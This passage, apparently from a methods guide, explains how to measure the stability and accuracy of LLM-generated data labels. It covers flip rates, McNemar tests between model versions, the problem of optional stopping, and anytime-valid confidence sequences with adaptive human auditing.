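A hand check measures the accuracy of one set of labels. If the developer runs the job again on the same items, some of the labels may change. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that rewording a prompt can shift labels even when the prompt's meaning stays the same, especially in tasks that require interpretation.

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, propose a protocol for measuring how much labels change with the wording of the prompt, the run and the model. The researcher calculates the flip rate, which is the share of items whose label changes when only one of these is varied, and Cohen's kappa between two prompts or two models.

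For a task with one label per item, the protocol recommends writing three to five wordings of the prompt and running each 20 times on each of two models, which gives 120 to 200 labels per item. At the Tamil project's price of $0.00035 per label, 200 labels for each of 200 items would cost $14. Labeling all 16,213 Tamil clips 200 times would cost over $1,100, so it makes sense to measure stability on a sample.

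Camuffo and colleagues found large shifts in models' answers in their own tests, but most came from comparisons of a single pair of business plans. Rewording the question shifted the answers by up to 28 percentage points, and adding that a famous investor backed one of the plans shifted them by about 13. The largest shift, 85 points, came from asking the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of the company's founder, which arguably changes the question.

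One pair of plans can't show how many labels would change in a real dataset. If the two plans are about equally good, small changes in the model's probabilities will flip the answer, but the answer would stay the same if one plan were clearly better. Most of the models were also older, such as GPT-4o. In the study of piano music, by contrast, GPT-4o's labels hardly changed between runs.

Suppliers can also change or withdraw a model. Camuffo and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed audit set and labelling it again with each new version. Suppose two runs of the old version differ on 10 of 500 items, and the old and new versions differ on 15. The extra five changes may be due to chance. But if 12 of the 15 went from positive to negative and 3 went the other way, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.035, which suggests the new version gives the positive label less often. A developer who labelled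 half of a dataset with each version would then have inconsistent labels in the training set.

Cheng and colleagues suggest testing an open model as a backup before the main model is retired, because an open model stays available once the developer has downloaded it. For every task on which a closed model did best, they found at least one open model with no statistically detectable difference in accuracy. But their method uses samples of 100 to 200 documents, which is too few to rule out a real difference. If exactly one of two models is right on 15% of 150 documents, the 95% margin for the gap in their accuracy is about 6 points either way.

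### Checking until the result looks good

Many developers will check some labels, look at the result, and check more if it is not convincing. This invalidates ordinary confidence intervals. A 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time if the developer calculates it once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. If the developer recalculates it at ten evenly spaced points as the sample grows, at least one of the ten intervals will miss the true value about 19% of the time. A developer who stops at the first pleasing result is more likely to stop at one of the intervals that miss.

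*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating an average over human labels, such as the share of clips that are positive or the share of machine labels that are right. The method produces a confidence sequence, a series of ranges that have at least a 95% probability of all containing the true value. The developer can therefore check the estimate after every label and stop at any point.

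To build the sequence, the method runs an imaginary bet against each possible value of the share, starting with a stake of 1. The bet against the true value is fair, so it has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever growing to 20. The method excludes every value whose bet reaches 20, and the remaining values form the range.

The method also uses earlier checks to estimate where the human label is hardest to predict from the models' answers, and gives those items a higher chance of human review. Inverse-probability weights then correct for the uneven selection. Every item keeps a minimum chance of review, which limits these weights. With a minimum of 5%, for example, no weight can exceed 20.

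In Gao and colleagues' simulations, this selection method needed 10.4% fewer human labels than random selection to reach a range 6 points wide. Choosing the items on which the models disagreed did clearly worse than random selection. Disagreement can help people find ambiguous texts, as Nakamura and colleagues propose, but it misses items on which all the models are equally unsure or make the same mistake.

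Gao and colleagues also tested the method on 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. They estimated how often a DeepSeek model picked the same answer as the person, which was about 62% of the time. The method needed about 870 human labels to narrow the estimate to a range 10 percentage points wide, while the best earlier method needed about 1,100. PPI with random checks, adapted to allow early stopping, needed more than either.

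Being able to stop at any time requires more human labels, though. If the developer fixed the sample size in advance, a plain random sample of about 360 human labels, with no help from any model, would give a range of the same width by the formula at the start of this section. In simulations with a budget of about 2,000 human labels, Gao and colleagues' method gave a range 3.4 points wide when they calculated it once at the end and 5.4 points wide when it had to remain valid throughout. For a routine check of a finished dataset, choosing the number beforehand takes fewer labels. The sequential method suits labels that keep arriving, where the developer must keep monitoring the error rate and cannot say in advance when the checking will end.
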